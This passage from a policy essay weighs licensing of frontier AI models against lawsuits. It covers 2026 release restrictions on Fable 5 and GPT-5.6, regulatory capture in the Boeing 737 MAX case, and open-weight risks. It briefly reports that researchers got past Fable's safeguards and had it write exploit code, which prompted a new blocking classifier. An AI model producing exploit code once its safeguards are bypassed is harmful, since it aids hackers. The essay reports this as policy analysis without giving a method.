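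The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that the process might be too weak. It notes that developers could decline to take part, that 30 days might not be enough to find the risks, and that the order provided no new money. The lack of money could cause delays, because an agency that has to review more models with the same staff will either take longer or look less carefully.

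### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to everyone, while only selected partners could use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government directive on June 12 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

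The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same code, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If so, withdrawing Fable did almost nothing to keep that ability away from hackers.

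Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with officials and training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier now blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1 after 19 days.

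Those 19 days include all three kinds of delay. Officials had in effect refused permission, Anthropic prepared new evidence and a new safeguard, and then it waited for a decision. Nobody outside the talks can tell how long each part took.

Review before release had not prevented any of this. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. A developer that passes a review can still lose its permission when someone finds a new weakness, and the same can happen to a drug maker. But the FDA gives a drug maker reasons and a chance for a hearing, while Anthropic had only what officials told it in conversation. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments." That seems right if the standard was that nobody should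 be able to get past any safeguard, since Anthropic doubts that any developer can achieve this. The government never published a standard, so it is hard to know whether that was the one it used.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

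OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reported that Altman told staff officials were approving access "customer by customer." The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month and thought it might have to stage the release, but it had not expected limits this severe. It accepted them as the quickest route to a full release but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

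The administration then approved a broad launch, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) gives July 9 as the date the model became available to everyone. Altman had written that OpenAI was planning to open access to all on June 26, so the delay was 13 days. Delays are rarely this easy to measure, because for most delayed products nobody knows when the company would otherwise have released them. The month of earlier previews apparently added no delay, since it ran alongside OpenAI's own preparations.

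Thirteen days is short compared with any drug review, but frontier models are replaced quickly. GPT-6 Astra came out 69 days after the GPT-5.6 preview began, so the restriction covered about a fifth of GPT-5.6's time as OpenAI's strongest model.

The restriction doesn't seem to have slowed development. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 64 days before the GPT-5.6 preview, so the gaps before and after the restriction are nearly the same, as the arithmetic predicts for a rule that controls only release. This evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI also chose to hold Astra back for extra safety tests, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. The company might have moved faster without the events of June.

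### A framework nobody has published

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order, the action against Anthropic and the approval of GPT-5.6 together amounted to licensing. He wrote that the president now determined the standards for new models, who got them early and when the public could have them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had earlier called the government's approach the worst kind of licensing system, because officials acted arbitrarily and after the fact.

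OpenAI would have broken no known law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, so any license requirement was at most de facto. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and that the order didn't invoke one. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's model off the market with a letter and a few hours' work. A company in that position may treat a request as mandatory, which delays its customers as long as a legal requirement would.

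Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which listed things that outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposed a compromise in which the tests would stay classified but developers could tell from a public threshold whether to expect a review. A lawsuit may provide some of the answers. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) announced that the group Protect Democracy was suing to enforce its request for information about the framework.

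### What the summer's delays can and cannot predict

The two cases show that officials can reach a decision about a frontier model within a few weeks when the White House is paying attention. But they were dealing with only two companies, both of which were cooperating. A permanent agency might have 20 applications a year, most of which would not interest senior officials. It would also have to give reasons that could survive an appeal, which takes time.

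A statutory license could be quicker in other respects. The government had no published standard in June, so Anthropic couldn't prepare the right evidence before its launch, and neither company had a date by which officials had to decide. With a published standard and a deadline, a developer could run the required tests during its own final checks and plan around the deadline. No one knows whether this would save more time than the extra procedure would add.

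Unreported delays may also exceed the visible ones. There is no public record of whether companies have postponed models or weakened their abilities for fear of what happened to Anthropic. There is also no list of models that officials examined and let through at once. An estimate of the typical delay based only on Fable and GPT-5.6 could therefore be too high or too low.

The dates also don't show whether the government treated companies alike. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the military's use of its models, and Conner thinks this dispute gives people little reason to trust the administration's motives. But he concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If politics affected the timing, the 19 days are weak evidence of how long an independent regulator would take.

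The next evidence on delay will come from outside audits. On September 29, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor who checks a company's controls once or twice a year need not delay any particular model, so audits should cause less delay than the June approvals did. The minimum standards for those controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

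## Whether licensing would entrench large companies, and the case for lawsuits instead

A license would probably cost a small developer more, relative to its size, than a large one. Critics therefore expect licensing to protect the companies that already lead the market, and some also expect those companies to gain control of the regulator. Hawley raised this second concern in May 2023, when he suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

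### Why a license might protect the leaders

According to the entrenchment argument, applying for a license would cost about the same for every developer, so small developers would be less able to afford it. Large developers would also help write the standards and choose ones they already meet. Rivals would then fail to get licenses, leaving the market to the large developers.

If an application cost $10 million in tests, documents and security, it would add 1% to a $1 billion training budget but 20% to a $50 million one. A weaker model would need fewer tests, but every applicant would still have to secure its computers and hire people who know the rules. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point to the drug industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.1 billion. That figure includes research, so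 it overstates the cost of approval alone.

There is better evidence that regulation hurts small companies more than large ones. In 1990 Lacy Glenn Thomas, one of the economists who had compared American and British drug development, found that stricter FDA rules had drastically reduced innovation by smaller drug companies. The largest companies also became somewhat less productive at research, but the sales they gained from having fewer competitors more than made up for it.

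Europe's data protection law, which took effect in 2018 and requires no license, had a similar but briefer effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% within a week. The websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of the year, except among advertising suppliers.

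Large AI companies would plausibly shape the standards, since they employ many of the experts. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state requires licenses in health care. But a strict AI standard could hurt the leaders most, because they have the most capable models. OpenAI opposed official approval of releases in both 2025 and 2026, which suggests it did not expect to gain from a strict license. It might still welcome a lenient license that newcomers found hard to get.

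The last step is doubtful at the frontier, where the cost of training already keeps most rivals out. A $10 million application would make little difference to a company that could raise $1 billion, though it could matter a great deal to a company just below that level, if the law covered such companies. A license might even help some newcomers, since official approval of a start-up's model could give some reassurance to a hospital that has never heard of the company.

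People also disagree about whether concentration would be bad. At the May 2023 Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 118-037*), Altman saw some benefit in having few companies at the frontier because there would be fewer to watch, though he wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice. Marcus feared that a handful of companies could influence people's beliefs through systems trained on data that outsiders knew nothing about. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), a personal blog post, argues that rules should favor newcomers because spreading power over AI more widely seems safer. That is a good argument if the main danger is a company or government with too much power, but each additional frontier developer adds to the risk that somebody will build or release a catastrophic model.

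### Covering only the largest developers

Altman answered the entrenchment argument by saying that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He warned against burdens that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't," according to Hendrix's transcript. Later bills similarly exempted developers that spend less than $1 billion or gave them lighter duties.

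Such an exemption may not last if the law defines its scope by compute. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $100 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $12.5 million after six years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. Altman also told the Senate that the threshold might have to be lowered as researchers found more efficient algorithms. If Congress had cut it to a tenth by then, a run costing $1.25 million would need a license.

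Guha and colleagues conclude that the number of models needing a license will probably grow, and that the agency could have more work than it can handle. License renewals would add to that work.

Congress could keep small companies exempt by raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper, or by defining it in dollars. But then a model that needed a license in 2027 might not need one in 2033, though it would be just as dangerous. The exemption is easy to defend while only large companies can build dangerous models. Once small companies can build them too, Congress would have to choose between regulating those companies and leaving some dangerous models unlicensed.

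### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case for licensing because they offer some of the best protection against entrenchment. A start-up that can't afford to train a frontier model can download one and adapt it. If licensing rules stopped developers from publishing strong models, start-ups would have to rent access to them from a few companies, which could raise prices or compete with their own customers.

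But nobody can recall published weights, so mistakes accumulate. Suppose developers publish eight strong models a year, and each has a 1% chance of containing a grave danger that nobody notices beforehand. After five years, there is a 33% chance that at least one dangerous model is permanently in circulation (1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>). If a company found the same danger in a model kept on its own computers, it could switch the model off.

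Guha and colleagues note that open access also helps outsiders find problems, just as openness has long helped people find and fix security flaws in software. The 2024 blog post credits open-source work with most of the recent progress in AI safety. The comparison with software is imperfect, because someone who wants to misuse an AI model can keep the old copy and, unlike the owner of a vulnerable computer, has no reason to install a better safeguard.

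A licensing agency could compromise between a ban and unrestricted publication. It might let Tamarack, the imaginary developer, publish its model's weights after selling access to the model for a year without serious trouble. The agency would learn about common faults during that year, but not what people can do with the model once they have removed its safeguards.

The agency could instead allow publication if the model added little to what people could already download. Small additions would compound under this rule, though it seems fair to each developer. If each new model is 5% more dangerous than the last, the tenth new model is about 60% more dangerous than the original.

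Guha and colleagues also suggest that controlling laboratories and suppliers of materials may work better against biological weapons than controlling AI. They based this partly on a comparison in which ChatGPT offered much the same pointers as Wikipedia, but that comparison is a poor guide to the models of 2026. The argument about materials doesn't depend on it, because an attacker needs a laboratory however good the instructions are. The argument doesn't apply to hacking, which requires no special materials.

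An American license would not bind developers abroad either. If a foreign company published equally capable weights, the danger would still reach the United States, even though the license had kept American developers out of that market.

### Agencies that serve the industry

Hawley told the hearing that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate," and said this had been true for a hundred years. Marcus had warned of rules that kept out small companies without changing what large ones did. Blumenthal worried that an agency without its own scientists and money could not keep up with the companies.

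An agency may approve a dangerous product because its officials sympathize with the maker, or because they don't understand the product. Hiring more experts should reduce the ignorance, but it could increase the sympathy if the experts come from the industry and hope to return to it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The FAA had certified the design in 2017.

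The House transportation committee published the results of its investigation in September 2020. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to fly the MAX without training their pilots in a simulator. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if regulators required that training.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The committee found that at least four Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but none told the agency.

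The FAA had also delegated most of the certification work to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the project's 91 certification plans, up from about a third at first, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency. In a company survey that year, 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure. In 2019, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for showing the system's safety were adequate.

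These findings support Blumenthal's warning at least as well as Hawley's. The FAA had too few people on the project and lacked important facts, some of which Boeing had hidden. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for what the FAA did after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. Officials may have trusted Boeing to finish in time, but the decision looks more like the leniency Hawley had in mind.

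Boeing had certified the MAX as an amendment to a design that the FAA first approved in 1967. Guha and colleagues raise the same problem for AI, asking when an update is substantial enough to require a new license. The FDA had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, so licensing AI for narrow purposes is feasible. The agency has begun to let their makers get approval in advance for a plan of limited future changes. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because one change can affect thousands of uses.

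Certification can be useful despite the MAX crashes, because even an agency that is too close to an industry can make its products much safer than they would otherwise be. From March 2009 to the end of 2018, accidents on scheduled American airlines killed one passenger.

### Protecting the agency's independence

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill relied on conflict-of-interest rules, which would make experts harder to hire. After the MAX crashes, Congress restricted delegation instead. A December 2020 law barred the FAA from delegating approval of critical design features until it had reviewed the maker's assumptions about how people would respond to them. The law also introduced fines for interfering with employees who act for the agency. These rules work only if officials can recognize a critical feature, and Boeing had played down the importance of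 MCAS.

Changing who pays the inspectors may help more. Guha and colleagues observe that an auditor is most independent if it takes no payment from the company. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested something close to this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

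An AI agency could copy the payment system fairly easily. Checking the auditors' work would be harder, because a second inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but two AI auditors may disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is adequate. Random assignment would also make little difference if only two or three firms were qualified.

Guha and colleagues suggest trying "regulatory sandboxes" before introducing licenses. In a sandbox, companies test new products under an agency's supervision, and both sides learn from the tests. This would give officials some of the expertise Blumenthal wanted, but they would get it by working closely with the companies, and regulatory capture, which worried Hawley, often begins that way.

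The government could also help small developers by testing their models for free. Taxpayers would have to pay for the tests, but developers would avoid much of the fixed cost behind the argument that licensing would entrench large companies.

### Hartzog's half measures

Even an independent agency might license the wrong thing. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023) criticized box-checking and called audits and certifications "half-measures" that could persuade lawmakers they had done enough and the public that there was little to worry about.

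The 737 MAX is a fair example, since Boeing had followed the procedures and held the certificate. But Hartzog also supported acting in advance. He wanted companies to have a sound basis for deploying a system, and outright bans on the most dangerous designs and uses. His objection is therefore strong against a license that a company earns by maintaining compliance programs, but much weaker against one it can lose because its model is unsafe.

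He also wanted the law to impose duties of loyalty and care on AI companies and to hold developers responsible for their design choices. In the 2025 essay *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues include private lawsuits among the stronger measures they recommend. They also object that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether some AI systems should exist at all. A licensing agency could ask that question only if Congress let it refuse a whole category of systems.

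### Letting people sue

Hawley proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company, alone or in a class action. His examples included people who had received false medical or election information. He compared this to crowdsourcing, because any injured person could bring evidence. An industry that might capture one agency would find it hard to capture all of the country's judges, juries and plaintiffs.

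Lawsuits have other advantages over licensing. Developers don't have to wait for permission, and nobody has to write a safety standard for every possible use beforehand. Courts also already exist, whereas Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief on the article by Guha and colleagues, warns that setting up a licensing agency and its standards would take months, if not years.

Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue. They can, under ordinary state law, but Marcus replied that existing laws predate AI and leave gaps. It was unclear, for instance, whether Section 230 protected AI companies, or what the law could do about someone who produced billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley thought Congress could easily settle the Section 230 question.

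Marcus also thought lawsuits would be too slow, since "litigation can take a decade or more," and he agreed with Hawley that they were in some ways slower than Congress. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful alone, and gave the example of IBM facing a $100 billion claim.

The 737 MAX cases give both positions some support. Boeing settled most of the families' claims, and in 2021 it accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in Ethiopia. But the first civil trial to reach a verdict ended only in November 2025, more than six years after that crash, when a jury awarded one family over $28 million. The FAA, by contrast, grounded the planes within three days of the crash.

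Lawsuits work worst for harms larger than a company can pay for, and they cannot compensate people who have died. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. If its developer is worth $20 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore gives it no financial reason to spend $50 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $1 billion in expected damage.

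Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap but probably not close it. American nuclear plant operators have to contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion for accidents, and the law limits their liability beyond that. Even with the fund in place, Congress still requires reactors to be licensed.

Proof is another difficulty. If someone used Tamarack's model to make a virus, the victims would have to show that the attacker had used that model and that its help had mattered. Tamarack would have records if the attacker had used its website, but there might be no evidence if the attacker had run downloaded weights on a private computer. Open-weight models are therefore a hard case for lawsuits as well as for licenses.

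Lawsuits could also favor large companies. OpenAI can pay lawyers for years, while one serious claim could ruin a start-up, even if the start-up would eventually have won. The threat of a lawsuit may also do too little to deter a start-up that is already close to failure, since it has little to lose by taking risks.

### Using both

Lawsuits seem best suited to harms that are fairly common, traceable, and small enough for the company to pay for, such as a chatbot that defames someone or gives dangerous medical advice. Licensing is more useful for rare disasters, where a lawsuit would come too late. The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley released in 2023 combined the two, so Hawley evidently thought someone could be suspicious of agencies and still support creating one.

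A license can weaken lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue a drug company over a warning label that the FDA had approved. The rulings differed largely because Congress had expressly limited state requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs. If Congress passed an AI licensing law without specifying whether it limited state lawsuits, developers would probably argue that a license protected them, and the courts could take years to decide.
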